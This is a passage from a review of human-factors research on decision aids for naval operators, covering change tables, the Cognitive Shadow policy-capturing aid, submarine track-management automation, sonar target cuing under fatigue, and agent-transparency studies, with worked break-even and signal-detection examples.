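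Vallières and colleagues attribute the contrast to overload. Someone with spare attention can use the table to catch what they missed on the radar, but someone already stretched has one more thing to monitor and has to keep deciding whether to look at it. They draw on the NSEEV model, in which people notice an event more readily if it stands out, takes little effort to look at, appears where they expect it and matters to their task. In the full task, the table did poorly on all four counts, since it was at the far right of the screen, did not distinguish important changes from trivial ones and served only one of four jobs. The researchers applied the model after seeing the results and did not use it to calculate predictions, so its good fit is weak support for their explanation.

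The workload ratings do not fit the overload explanation well, because they do not show that the full task was more demanding. Among students without the table, those who only watched for changes rated their mental load at 7.2, while those who also classified aircraft and fired missiles rated it at 6.3. Ratings from different groups are hard to compare, however, because each person judges a task against their own idea of a hard one.

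Another possible explanation is that the table saved more work in the detection task than in the full task. In the detection task, a student could select a row, check one entry giving the threat level and press the button. Rows for changes already reported turned grey. In the full task, a student who saw a row reporting a drop in altitude still had to select the aircraft, count its five cues and classify it again. Also, only eight of the 33 changes the table listed in each scenario were critical, so its precision as a warning of danger was 24%. Like the table, the TADMUS display was an extra screen, but it spared officers some of the remembering and subtracting.

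Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues (2012), in an earlier conference paper, *Supporting change detection in complex dynamic situations*, found that a version of CHEX with less information on the screen was still ineffective in the full task. This weakens the idea that clutter was the main problem. The 2016 paper suggests ranking the changes by importance or marking them on the radar itself. Ranking would require the software to judge which changes matter, and the operator would then have to catch its mistakes as well.

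Layout might also have affected the results, because adding the table made the radar display smaller and put the aircraft closer together. Vallières and colleagues think this effect was negligible, since the symbols stayed the same size. A comparison group with an empty panel in the same place would have shown whether they were right, and would also have tested their suggestion that the mere presence of a tool disrupts people.

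### Timelines and interruptions

A table of past events should be most useful to someone who has just looked away. Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues (2015), in *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment*, tested this with 62 students in three groups. One group had no aid, one had a change table modelled on CHEX, and one had a timeline that showed each aircraft as a bar moving towards a line marking its arrival at the ship. In half the scenarios, the screen went blank for 24 seconds and the students answered three yes-or-no questions, which stood in for a superior's request for information. No aircraft turned hostile during the interruption or within 20 seconds of it, so any delay came from the break in concentration, not from missed events.

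After the interruption, students took 2.1 seconds to make their first click without an aid, 2.6 seconds with the table and 3.0 with the timeline. These delays matter little in themselves, but students with either aid also shot down hostile aircraft later, when they were closer to the ship. The difference was significant for the timeline and just short of significance for the table. Students with the aids also shot aircraft down later in uninterrupted scenarios, so the aids seem to have worsened the defence in general, not only recovery from interruptions. These students showed no sign of catching up over the session as they grew used to the aids.

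The eye tracker recorded where students first looked when the screen came back. Without an aid, 117 of 165 first looks went to the outer part of the radar. Only three did with the timeline and none with the table; students looked at the centre instead. Hodgetts and colleagues suggest that people with an aid may have narrowed their attention under high load. The layout might also explain part of the difference, since a panel on the right changes the space available for the radar.

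An earlier experiment with the simulation, cited by Hodgetts and colleagues, found better situation awareness with both aids. Together, the two studies suggest that an aid can improve people's answers about the situation while they defend the ship less well, so testing only awareness would have led to recommending the aids.

### Cognitive Shadow

Cognitive Shadow, which Daniel Lafond of the defence company Thales developed with Laval researchers, adds almost nothing to the screen unless the operator does something unexpected. Unlike the rule-based aids in the earlier experiments, it learns from decisions that people have made. Forecasting researchers had already advocated this idea, which they called judgmental bootstrapping, and *Improving judgmental forecasts with judgmental bootstrapping and task feedback support* (O'Connor, Remus and Lim, 2005) tested it as an aid to human forecasters.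 A model of a person's past judgements can help that person because it applies their usual reasoning every time, whereas people get tired and distracted.

It works as follows:

1. The software records each track's cues and the label the person gave it.
2. A learning algorithm fits a model that predicts the person's label from the cues. One suitable type is a decision tree, a series of questions such as "are weapons detected?" that ends in a label.
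3. For each new track, the model predicts the label this person would normally give.
4. In shadowing mode, the software waits for the person's decision and alerts them only if it differs from the prediction. In recommendation mode, it shows the prediction before they decide.
5. The person keeps or changes the label, and the software uses the response to update the model.

Researchers who model judgements in this way usually use a linear model, which adds up weighted cues. A decision tree can represent shortcuts that a weighted sum cannot. In the frigate task, two harmless cues out of five rule out "hostile", so a student in a hurry may stop checking after finding two, and a tree can reproduce that. Vallières, Lafond and colleagues (2015) point out in *Capturing Non-linear Judgment Policies Using Decision Tree Models of Classification Behavior* that flexible algorithms may produce more accurate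 models or poor ones. The German team ran into this problem when its adjusted limits for pupils and heartbeat failed on new people.

In *Comparing Two Decision Support Modes Using the Cognitive Shadow Online Policy-Capturing System* (2020), Lafond, Labonté and colleagues compared recommendations, shadowing and no aid in a simulated aircraft threat evaluation task. Recommendations gave no advantage over working unaided, while shadowing made both the people and the model more accurate. Neither mode affected workload. People trusted shadowing less at first, but the difference soon faded. When the researchers removed the tool without warning, those who had used shadowing kept their advantage.

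That last result is encouraging for the return to manual control because it suggests that the alerts taught people something beyond correcting individual labels. It may also help explain why shadowing worked better. In shadowing mode, people must judge each aircraft before receiving any advice, and they get feedback only on decisions that deserve a second look. With recommendations, they can read the answer first and never practise making the judgement themselves.

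Recommendations may also degrade the model. If people simply accept its suggestions, it trains on its own earlier outputs and gradually stops learning about the person. The researchers did not test this explanation, but it fits their finding that shadowing improved the model's accuracy as well as the people's.

A newer layer, which Lafond's group calls a meta-model, predicts when Cognitive Shadow is likely to be wrong. Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026), in *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, describe it as a second model that detects patterns in the first model's errors and uses the features of the situation to estimate the first model's reliability. For example, if the first model were right about 90% of vessels overall but only 60% of those that had switched off their automatic identification signal, the second model would learn the pattern,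 and the operator would see 60% next to the advice on such a vessel instead of a misleading 90%. Showing this figure is a simple form of transparency and is close to the self-monitoring that Johnson recommended for weapons aids.

The figure is only as reliable as the standard for counting errors. If the software counts an error whenever its prediction differs from the person's choice, the figure measures how predictable the person is, and a mistake the person always makes will receive high confidence. Comparing predictions with the truth requires knowing the truth, which a simulator can supply, but at sea the crew often never learns what a passing vessel was doing.

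### The 2026 baseline with vessels

The study by Schulze and colleagues is part of a programme to test Cognitive Shadow and its meta-model on maritime surveillance, with growing traffic in the Canadian Arctic in mind. The published results are a baseline in which participants had no AI. The researchers excluded four low-scoring outliers and analysed the remaining 35 people, nearly 89% of whom were students. Because of the exclusions, this group may look slightly better than the people recruited.

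In each 12-minute scenario, participants labelled 30 vessels as friendly, uncertain or suspect by counting how many of seven features appeared as red squares. Up to two red squares meant friendly, three or four meant uncertain, and five or more meant suspect. The features changed one-third and two-thirds of the way through, so participants had to check vessels again. They had the rule on a sheet during training but worked from memory in the three test scenarios, which involved damaged sensors, a blockade, and hostile vessels infiltrating a search and rescue operation.

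Mean accuracy was 80.8%, ranging from 77.0% in the blockade to 84.9% in the search and rescue scenario. Participants recognised 96% to 97% of friendly vessels but far fewer suspect ones. The table gives the results per 100 suspect vessels in each scenario, calculated from the published recall and precision.

| Test scenario | Suspect vessels labelled suspect | Suspect vessels given a lower label | Other vessels wrongly labelled suspect |
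|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged sensors | 71 | 29 | About 4 |
| Blockade | 60 | 40 | About 3 |
| Search and rescue | 75 | 25 | About 5 |

Participants rated most of the misjudged suspects as uncertain and rarely confused suspect with friendly. For a crew, that makes the errors less serious than the table alone suggests, since an uncertain vessel may still get some attention. But in the blockade scenario, participants underrated nearly 15 suspect vessels for every vessel they wrongly rated as suspect (40.4 against 2.75 before rounding).

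Schulze and colleagues interpret this as a conservative strategy of preferring the less threatening label unless the evidence is strong. This makes people less likely to accuse innocent vessels but puts the ship at risk. The pattern may also have simpler causes. Someone who overlooks a red square will always count too few, and counting four instead of five turns a suspect vessel into an uncertain one. Someone who fails to recheck a vessel after its features change will keep an outdated label. The researchers recorded how quickly people caught such changes and how often they left vessels unclassified, but the baseline paper does not report those results.

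Participants also had poor situation awareness. They averaged between 57% and 67% on the QUASA questions, where guessing would score 50%, and their confidence was slightly higher than their accuracy. The researchers wanted the scenarios to be similar in workload, confidence and awareness so that they could reuse them later, and they found no significant differences. This is weak evidence of similarity, because the degrees of freedom match an analysis that treats ratings from the same people in four scenarios as if they came from 136 different people, which makes real differences harder to detect.

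Two more phases were planned when the paper appeared in April 2026. In the first, Cognitive Shadow will recommend a label whenever a participant selects a vessel, and in the second it will add a confidence value. The researchers will also measure trust. Showing a label on selection sounds like the recommendation mode, which had no advantage over working unaided in the 2020 comparison. Adding a shadowing condition would show whether that result holds for vessels.

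### Can a model of someone's choices correct them?

Schulze and colleagues collected the baseline partly to train Cognitive Shadow, so the aid would learn from people who underrated between a quarter and two-fifths of the suspect vessels. It tends to learn the most common label for each kind of vessel, so whether it could do better than those people depends on how their errors are distributed.

If the errors are random, the model can correct them. Suppose participants label 60 of 100 suspect vessels correctly and are equally likely to be right about every kind of suspect vessel. "Suspect" is then the most common label for each kind, so the model learns to give it every time. In shadowing mode, the software would flag all 40 mistakes, and people who followed every alert would label all 100 correctly.

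The errors are more likely to cluster near the boundary, where overlooking one square changes the answer. In the invented example below, participants again label 60 of 100 suspect vessels correctly.

| Red squares | Vessels | People say suspect | Label the model learns | Mistakes the software flags | Correct labels it flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 50 | 20 | Uncertain | 0 | 20 |
| Six | 30 | 24 | Suspect | 6 | 0 |
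| Seven | 20 | 16 | Suspect | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | | 10 | 20 |

Now the software flags twice as many correct labels as mistakes. People who followed every alert would recognise 50 suspect vessels, ten fewer than without the software. The software would also not flag the 30 vessels with five red squares that people had labelled uncertain, and people could easily take the lack of an alert as confirmation. A meta-model trained on agreement with people would not fix this, because the model predicts their usual mistake fairly well.

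A model can correct a person's consistent errors if it learns from somebody else who does not make them. Schulze and colleagues describe Cognitive Shadow as a way to capture expert strategies, and an expert's model could help a novice in this way. Combining the choices of several experts would cancel out individual quirks but not shared ones. Officers in the TADMUS simulator commonly kept their first assessment of a track, and a model trained on all of a ship's officers might learn the same habit. Using someone else's model also loses an attraction of the original idea, which is that people may find it easier to trust a model of their own judgement.

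In this task, engineers could program the counting rule and get every vessel right. Learning from people makes sense for judgements that nobody has managed to write down as a rule, but in those cases it is also hardest to tell whether the people were right.

One exception is a person who judges every vessel correctly when looking at it but consistently forgets to look again. A model trained only on the labels and the features visible at the time would not learn the forgetting. Applied to the current features of a vessel whose label is out of date, it would predict a different label and could alert the person, much as the Dutch system compares its two records of each track. The software would have to keep rechecking vessels that nobody has selected, but in the next phase the recommendation is due to appear only when a participant selects a vessel.

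## Automated track management for submarine crews: Australian experiments

With the Canadian aids, the operator of the simulated frigate still did most of the work. At the University of Western Australia, the psychologist Shayne Loft and his colleagues have studied how much of a similar job a computer should do, and how well people cope when it makes a mistake. Their experiments are set in a submarine's control room, the equivalent of a warship's operations room. The participants were mostly students, and the automation was simulated, so the experimenters decided when it would fail.

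### The track manager's job

A submerged submarine seldom sends out sonar pulses, because they would reveal its position. Its crew listens instead, which gives the direction of a sound but not its distance, so they must work out a contact's location from how its bearing changes over time. *Go Deeper, Go Deeper*, a study of submarine command teams, describes a typical operation in which the team covertly follows a priority contact while managing the tracks of everything else nearby to keep the submarine safe.

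Loft's task is a simplified version of this work for one person at a computer. Participants follow each contact's position and heading on a display, classify it from its behaviour, mark its closest point of approach and dive when necessary.

The closest point of approach is the smallest distance that will separate the contact and the submarine if neither changes course or speed. If r is the contact's position relative to the submarine and v its velocity relative to the submarine, it arrives there after a time

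t = −(r · v) ÷ |v|²

Suppose a contact is six nautical miles east and eight north of the submarine, moving due south at 10 knots relative to it. Then r · v is 8 × (−10) = −80 and |v|² is 100, so t is 0.8 hours. After 48 minutes the contact will be six nautical miles due east of the submarine, and it will then move away.

Given a contact's course and speed, software can immediately calculate when the contact will be closest. An operator at a display has to keep checking each contact to catch the moment when the distance stops shrinking, and with many contacts, this checking takes most of the effort. But checking is also how the operator learns where everything is, so software that removes the need for it may mark each closest approach accurately while leaving the operator with a poorer picture of the situation.

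### From gathering information to acting

Chen, Visser and colleagues (2017) started with a modest degree of automation. In the three experiments of *Optimizing the Balance Between Task Automation and Human Manual Control in Simulated Submarine Track Management*, the software gathered and analysed information but made no decisions, and the researchers varied when it ran.

When the automation ran all the time, people performed better and reported less workload than people without it, but their situation awareness was worse. When people could switch it on and off themselves, performance and workload improved moderately, but situation awareness was still worse. When it switched itself on and off according to task load, it improved neither performance nor workload, and situation awareness was again worse.

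That last result is hard to reconcile with the gains in the Dutch trial, but the two systems differed. The Australian software responded to the operator's load rather than to unfinished work, so it could activate while the operator was still coping. It also left every decision to the operator, whereas the Dutch system could take over a whole track.

None of the three arrangements significantly harmed people's performance when they returned to manual control. But with every kind of automation, people did worse on an unautomated task that used the same information. This would be expected if people who watch contacts to classify them also pick up, without extra effort, what they need for the other task. An experiment that scored only the automated tasks would have missed this decline.

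In *The Benefits and Costs of Low and High Degree of Automation*, Tatasciore, Bowden and colleagues (2020) gave undergraduates either low-degree automation, which gathered and analysed information, high-degree automation, which recommended decisions, or no automation. Late in the session, the software either disappeared or gave wrong advice. Earlier research had suggested that the higher degree would help more while it worked, but would reduce awareness more and make the return to manual control harder.

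The first half of that prediction held, as recommendations improved performance and lowered workload compared with both other conditions, while the information software helped only moderately. But both degrees of automation harmed the task that people still did alone by about the same amount, and the information software also reduced awareness. Students coped with returning to manual control when they knew that the software was off, and with wrong advice from the recommending software.

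*Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (Tatasciore et al., 2022) compared participants who had no automation, participants who received recommendations, and participants whose software carried out the actions itself. Recommendations again improved performance on the automated tasks and lowered workload, but worsened performance on the remaining task. When the software carried out the actions, the automated tasks were done perfectly because participants no longer did them, and workload fell. Awareness, performance on the remaining task and the later return to manual control were no worse than without automation.

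Late in the session, the software classified contacts wrongly. People whose software acted for them were less likely to notice than people who had received recommendations, and immediately after the failure they classified contacts less accurately than people who had never had automation. People who receive recommendations have to do something about each contact, so they look at it at least once, which people whose software acts for them don't need to do. The standard tests of awareness and workload did not predict the problem, since the design in which the software acted had the best results on those measures.

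Loft's group has also looked for measures that would give such a warning. *Using Situation Awareness and Workload to Predict Performance in Submarine Track Management* (Loft, 2018) recommends adapting automation to operator states that predict later performance, such as workload, but says the effect of changes in one person's awareness needs more research. The Dutch officers' workload ratings stayed level while unidentified tracks accumulated, which is a reason for caution.

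### When more automation pays

These experiments measure how much automation helps when it works and how much harm it does when it fails. Whether it is worth having therefore depends on how often it fails.

Let p be the share of occasions on which the software fails. When it works, person and software together do better than the person alone by a gain G. When it fails, they do worse by a loss L. The average change from using the software is

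(1 − p) × G − p × L

This is above zero as long as (1 − p) × G is larger than p × L, which rearranges to

p < G ÷ (G + L)

The right-hand side is the break-even failure rate, above which people would do better on average without the software. The same formula compares two degrees of automation if G is the extra gain from the higher degree and L is the extra loss.

In an invented example, a person working alone classifies 80 of every 100 contacts correctly. Software that highlights useful information raises this to 90 when the highlighting is right and lowers it to 70 when it is wrong. Software that recommends a label raises it to 97 when the label is right but lowers it to 40 when the label is wrong, because people tend to accept the label.

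| Share of contacts on which the software is wrong | Person alone | With highlighting | With recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 90 | 97 |
| 10% | 80 | 88 | 91.3 |
| 30% | 80 | 84 | 79.9 |
| 50% | 80 | 80 | 68.5 |

Highlighting breaks even with the unaided person when the software is wrong on 10 ÷ (10 + 10), or 50%, of contacts. Recommendations break even at 17 ÷ (17 + 40), or about 30%, and they beat highlighting only when the software is wrong on fewer than 7 ÷ (7 + 30), or about 19%. A navy choosing between the two would therefore need a fairly good estimate of the failure rate under the conditions in which the ship will use the software.

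*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites a rule of thumb from Wickens and Dixon that automation may be worse than none when it is right less than about 70 to 75% of the time. By the formula, a break-even failure rate of 25 to 30% means that a failure does 2.3 to 3 times as much harm as a success does good. That ratio is a poor guide for a submarine, though it may be a fair average for laboratory tasks in which every error counts the same. If missing one nearby warship does a crew as much harm as 500 correct classifications do good, the break-even failure rate is 1 ÷ 501, or 0.2%.

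An average failure rate can also hide the conditions in which an aid is reliable. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* reports a periscope simulation in which 98 undergraduates received automated advice on the type and heading of ships in 96 images. The advice was right for exactly half of the images. It was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog, and it was right for 67% of near ships and 33% of distant ones. Together, these figures imply that in haze the advice was right about every near ship and wrong about every distant one. The aid's average would fail most break-even tests, but an operator who worked out this pattern and used the aid only in clear weather and for near ships in haze would always get correct advice.

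The formula treats L as fixed, but each failure probably does more damage when failures are rare. People who see an error every few contacts keep checking, while people who have seen none for weeks may stop. If so, the loss measured in an experiment with frequent failures will be too small, and the break-even rate calculated from it will be too generous. Experiments with a single, late failure are therefore more informative than those with many.

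### Noticing a failure that happens once

Much of the recent work on single failures comes from the same university but uses air traffic control, where the operator looks for pairs of aircraft on course to come too close. Like track management, this involves following many moving symbols and working out which will meet, but the participants were not handling a warship's or submarine's contacts.

In one experiment, 192 people used software that highlighted conflicts and near-misses for them to resolve, software that resolved the conflicts itself, or both. The automation failed once. When people had both kinds and only the resolving software failed, they noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had the resolving software alone, and their miss rate was eight percentage points lower. The highlighting still marked the pair of aircraft whose conflict the resolving software had left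 unresolved.

When the highlighting failed too, people with both kinds of automation had a miss rate 15 percentage points higher than people with the resolving software alone. People with only the highlighting did worst, with a miss rate 42 points higher. They had apparently come to look only at what was highlighted, so they overlooked unmarked conflicts. Although a low degree of automation was the cautious choice, it did not protect them.

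Adding the highlighting gains eight points if it keeps working when the resolving software fails, and loses 15 if both fail. By the same break-even formula, it improves performance overall if it fails in fewer than 8 ÷ (8 + 15), or 35%, of the cases in which the resolving software fails. Whether a real system would meet that condition depends on its design, since two programs that use the same sensor data will often fail together.

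The 35% figure is rough because a single failure gives only one yes-or-no result per person. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 48 people, so an eight-point difference is about four people. The 42-point difference is about 20 people and is much harder to attribute to chance.

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, found what looks like the opposite. When automation failed to resolve a conflict, people using lower-degree automation stepped in faster than people using higher-degree automation. The two results can both be true, because response time measures how quickly people act on a failure, while the larger differences in the other experiment concern people who never noticed it. How the lower-degree software fails probably matters too, since a missing highlight gives the operator nothing to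 react to.

Griffiths and colleagues also asked participants at intervals about their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement, to see whether the answers predicted how they would handle a failure. The degree of automation did not change the relationship between the answers and how participants handled the failure. An earlier paper from the group, *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2024), proposes that adaptive systems could detect when an operator is vulnerable and act before performance drops. The German team had trouble recognising high workload from pupils and heartbeats, which suggests this would be difficult in practice. Asking operators directly is simpler, but they can't keep filling in questionnaires while running a control room.

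### Trained sonar operators and automatic cues

Most of the evidence on track management comes from students, but one recent study of underwater work tested people who do the job. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) studied how operators search for dangerous objects on the seabed by scrolling through sonar images collected by uncrewed vehicles. They recruited 41 active-duty US military personnel with formal training in the task and analysed data from 36, excluding five who might have slept during the experiment.

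Participants searched sonar images from practice missions into which the researchers had inserted artificial targets. Each image strip held five objects of the main type they were told to look for and five of two other types. In some sessions, software drew a dashed circle around objects that might be of the main type. The participant accepted or rejected each circle, then marked the object, named its type and rated their confidence from one to five. The software missed some targets and circled some harmless objects, at rates similar to those of the systems in service. Those rates are secret, so outsiders cannot calculate a break-even rate for the software.

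Participants stayed awake for about 24 hours and did four sessions, at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., about 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next morning. Each person worked without the circles in one of the two daytime sessions and with them in the other three.

In the daytime, participants found almost the same share of the main targets with the circles (79.4%) as without them (78.7%). They took 103 minutes on average with the circles and 89 without, though the evidence that the circles slowed them down is weak. The scoring was slightly biased against the software, because the researchers counted a miss if a participant marked a target correctly but rejected the circle around it, a mistake that nobody could make without the circles.

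The published false-alarm rates, around 80% in both conditions, are high partly because of how the researchers calculated them. They divided false alarms by the sum of false alarms and correct rejections, and a correct rejection required the participant to identify an object of another target type or to reject a wrong circle. They did not count the many rocks and ripples that participants rightly passed over. The rates therefore show that participants marked many harmless things, but not that they marked four-fifths of those on the seabed.

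In the daytime, participants accepted 78% of the correct circles and 27% of the wrong ones, so they used judgement but still missed many of the software's mistakes. Perhaps they gained so little because the circles mostly marked objects that a trained person would have found anyway. That would also explain why such advice can look better in experiments with beginners.

By the last session, the participants' average alertness, estimated from a wristband, had dropped from 83 to 58 on a scale where scores under 70 signal impairment. They still found 78.3% of the main targets, with fewer false alarms than in the daytime, and finished in 73 minutes instead of 103. But they became worse at judging their own answers. On a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their score fell from 0.75 to 0.70. Their average confidence in false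 alarms rose from 2.1 to 2.5, while their confidence in correct detections stayed at about 3.6. The drop is small, but commanders use the confidence ratings to decide what to send to inspect or destroy an object, so a tired operator who is slightly too confident that a rock is a target can waste a mission. The participants' trust in the software also declined over the night.

The steady hit rate is consistent with Smith and colleagues' expectation that the software would protect performance against fatigue, but it is not evidence for it. Nobody worked without the circles at night, so tired operators might have held steady without any help. The night sessions were also everyone's third and fourth, and practice seems to have mattered a good deal. Participants who worked without circles in the evening, after a session that morning, took 73 minutes, while those who did so in their first session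 took 105. That difference is as large as the whole speed-up that the tired participants showed. A comparison group that worked all four sessions without circles would have separated the effects of practice, fatigue and software.

Ten targets is also a lot for a 90-minute session. Operators at sea often search an entire set of images and find nothing, which makes it harder to stay attentive and gives the circles very low precision.

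### How far the laboratory is from a submarine

The gap in frequency is wider still for failures of automation. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* reports three vessel-classification experiments. In the first, the software was right between 60% and 90% of the time, depending on the stage, so participants met a wrong answer every few contacts. The researchers changed the rate without telling them. These are good conditions for studying how people learn. But if a submarine's software misclassified one contact in 1,000 and the crew handled 50 contacts a day, the crew would meet a failure about once in 20 days, and an operator who stood a third of the watches would meet one about every two months.

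A crew learns little from experience about failures that rare. After n correct answers in a row, the crew can be 95% sure only that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. To be equally sure that the software's failure rate was under the 0.2% break-even rate from the warship example, they would need about 1,500 consecutive correct answers, all checked against the truth, and a crew at sea can seldom check them.

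Even in the experiments with one late failure, students had used the software only briefly and had learned the manual task the same day. A sailor who has let software mark closest points of approach for a whole deployment may have lost some of that skill, which the National Academies list among the usual effects of supervising automation. The finding that students managed the return to manual control therefore shows that the switch itself is not too abrupt, but it is not evidence of how a crew that is out of practice would manage.

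*Go Deeper, Go Deeper* found that the way a control-room team carried out its mission changed which operators were under the greatest demand and where bottlenecks formed. Software that frees the track manager might move the bottleneck to whoever has to check its output, and an experiment with one participant can't detect this. Researchers could test for it in the control-room simulation that Michailovs used, where teams combine information to fix the positions of contacts, by adding automation and making it fail.

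Students also differ from submariners in that they use the software because the experiment provides it. Submarines already have some automated functions. On newer boats, for example, the optronics mast, a camera mast that has replaced the periscope, can scan the whole horizon automatically in seconds, but the operator chooses whether to use this function. Observers have noted that crews are reluctant to use it, possibly because they know the existing drills well or doubt that the automation is reliable. For crews that leave the function off, the gain G in the formula is zero, and the over-reliance studied in the experiments is not yet a problem.

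## Advice on sending uncrewed vehicles: does showing the reasoning help?

A related group of experiments varies how much of the software's reasoning operators can see, whereas the submarine experiments varied how much of the job the software did. The theory is that operators who can see why an aid recommends something will know when to ignore it. In most of these experiments, one person directs uncrewed vehicles in the air, on land and at sea. The aid is again simulated.

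Mercado and colleagues (2016) used an early version of the task in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*. Participants gave orders to a mixed group of vehicles through a computer interface, and a program recommended a best and a second-best plan for every mission. Loft's group has since run a simpler version many times.

### Choosing between two vehicles

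In the Australian task, a map shows a search area and two vehicles, each an aircraft, a ground vehicle or a surface vessel. Each vehicle has separate scores for travel time, how easily others could detect it and fuel use, and lower scores are better. Each measure has a percentage weight based on how much it matters for the mission. The map also shows four hazards or other conditions, such as storms or traffic, which change a vehicle's scores if they lie on its path. The right choice is, in effect, the vehicle that does better on measures with more than half of the total weight.

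An aid called the Recommender labels its choice Plan A and the other vehicle Plan B. The participant has between 24 and 60 seconds, depending on the experiment, to accept Plan A or pick Plan B, and then learns which was right. Here is an invented mission:

| Measure | Weight | Boat | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to destination | 45% | 30 | 36 |
| Ease of discovery | 45% | 20 | 15 |
| Fuel | 10% | 50 | 60 |

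The boat is better on time and fuel, which together make up 55% of the weight. If a storm on its path raises its time from 30 to 44, the aircraft becomes better on time and discovery, which make up 90%. An aid that doesn't account for the storm would wrongly recommend the boat.

### Three levels of explanation

Most of these experiments take their levels of transparency from the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which US Army researchers developed. Each level adds to the one before.

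| Level | What the display adds | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The plan | The aid's goal and what it proposes | "Plan A: boat", with taller table rows for time and discovery because they matter most |
| 2. The reasoning | Why it proposes this | The boat marked "better" on time and fuel, with bars comparing the final scores |
| 3. The projected outcome and its uncertainty | What the aid expects to happen, and how sure it is | A symbol above each bar for every hazard the aid counted, with the amount it added or subtracted. Some designs also state, for example, that the effect of fog is uncertain |

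At level 2, the operator sees a time of 30 for the boat and has to recalculate it to discover that it should be 44. At level 3, the operator can find the mistake by comparing the graph with the map, because the storm symbol is missing above the boat's bar. The Recommender's errors are always a missed hazard or a wrong amount, so an operator who looks can find every one, which makes the task a favourable test of transparency.

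Some experiments compare level 1 alone with all three levels, while others compare levels 1 and 2 combined with all three. The Australian displays also mostly leave out the uncertainty information that is part of level 3.

### More right advice accepted, but no more wrong advice caught

A review by the Australian defence research organisation DST Group found only five studies that had varied transparency. The early results were encouraging. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, describes one experiment in which more transparency improved both correct acceptance and correct rejection of advice, and a similar one in which people chose more of the right plans.

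Showing uncertainty had mixed effects. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency*, Stowers and colleagues (2016) found that operators performed better and relied more on key parts of the interface, but seemed to find the interface less usable. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) found that adding uncertainty did not raise trust further. The wider benefits of transparency in that work did not require a higher workload.

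Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) summarise three experiments in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. In Mercado's experiment and a 2020 one by Stowers and colleagues, transparency made people use advice more accurately without slowing them down or adding to their workload. But in a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, participants given more transparency agreed with the aid more often, rejected less of its wrong advice and became worse at telling good advice from bad.

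The results of later Australian experiments fall between these. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) compared level 2 with level 3. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft compared level 1 with level 3, as did two experiments in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025). The table shows what changed when participants saw more information. Nearly all the participants were students.

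| Experiment | People | Advice was right | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Time for a correct decision | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gegoff and colleagues (2023) | 193 | 65% or 90% | 88% to 94% | No reliable change | 18.0 to 13.5 seconds | 57.6 to 53.0 out of 100 |
| Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft | 131 | 75% | Rose | No reliable change | Fell | Fell slightly |
| Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), first | 73 | 80% | 88% to 92% | No reliable change | No reliable change | Not compared |
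| Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), second | 88 | 80% | Rose | No reliable change | Fell | No reliable change |

The acceptance figures for 2023 are stricter than the others, because participants also had to say correctly whether the aid's information was accurate.

Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) pooled six of the group's experiments, including their own two. Across the six, more transparency led people to accept more of the right advice, decide faster, report less workload and trust the aid more. It did not help them reject wrong advice, and it made them more inclined to agree with the aid. The experiments all come from one laboratory and use one task, but they include the disappointing results as well as the good ones.

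### Is agreeing more often a mistake?

Researchers usually treat this readiness to agree as a warning sign of over-reliance. Signal detection theory separates it from the ability to tell right advice from wrong. Let H be the share of right advice a person accepts and F the share of wrong advice they accept, and let z convert a share into the matching point on a bell curve. Then

ability to discriminate: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

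readiness to agree: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)], where a more negative number means more agreement

Suppose an operator accepts 88% of right advice and rejects 70% of wrong advice, so F is 30%. That gives d′ = 1.70 and c = −0.33. With more transparency, the same operator accepts 94% of right advice and still rejects 70% of wrong advice, which gives d′ = 2.08 and c = −0.52. (In the first 2025 experiment, c moved from −0.30 to −0.48.) The operator has become better at telling right advice from wrong, but accepts more right advice without rejecting any more wrong advice. If c had stayed at −0.33, the operator would have accepted 91% of right advice and rejected 76% of wrong advice.

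| Invented operator | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions per 100, if 80% of advice is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less transparency | 88% | 70% | 84.4 |
| More transparency, readier to agree | 94% | 70% | 89.2 |
| More transparency, no readier to agree | 91% | 76% | 88.4 |

Agreeing more often gives slightly more correct decisions. When the advice is usually right and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a perfectly rational operator with this level of discrimination would agree even more readily than these students did, with c at ln(0.2 ÷ 0.8) ÷ 2.08 = −0.67. The mistakes are equally bad in the laboratory task, since either one sends the wrong vehicle. So the shift towards agreement does not show that the students were careless.

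On a warship, accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice can do different amounts of harm. In the example, keeping c unchanged becomes the better policy once accepting wrong advice is about 1.7 times as harmful as rejecting right advice. Sending a slower boat on a search might not meet that condition, but firing on an airliner because an aid misidentified it certainly would. The finding that transparency does not change rejection rates therefore matters more for weapons than for the vehicle task studied.

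### What does make people catch wrong advice

Gegoff and colleagues (2023) varied how often the aid's advice was right, told participants in general terms how reliable it was, and gave them feedback after each mission. With level 2 displays, people using the less reliable aid rejected more of its good advice, a problem called disuse. With level 3 displays, this difference disappeared, presumably because people could check each recommendation on its merits instead of relying on the aid's reputation.

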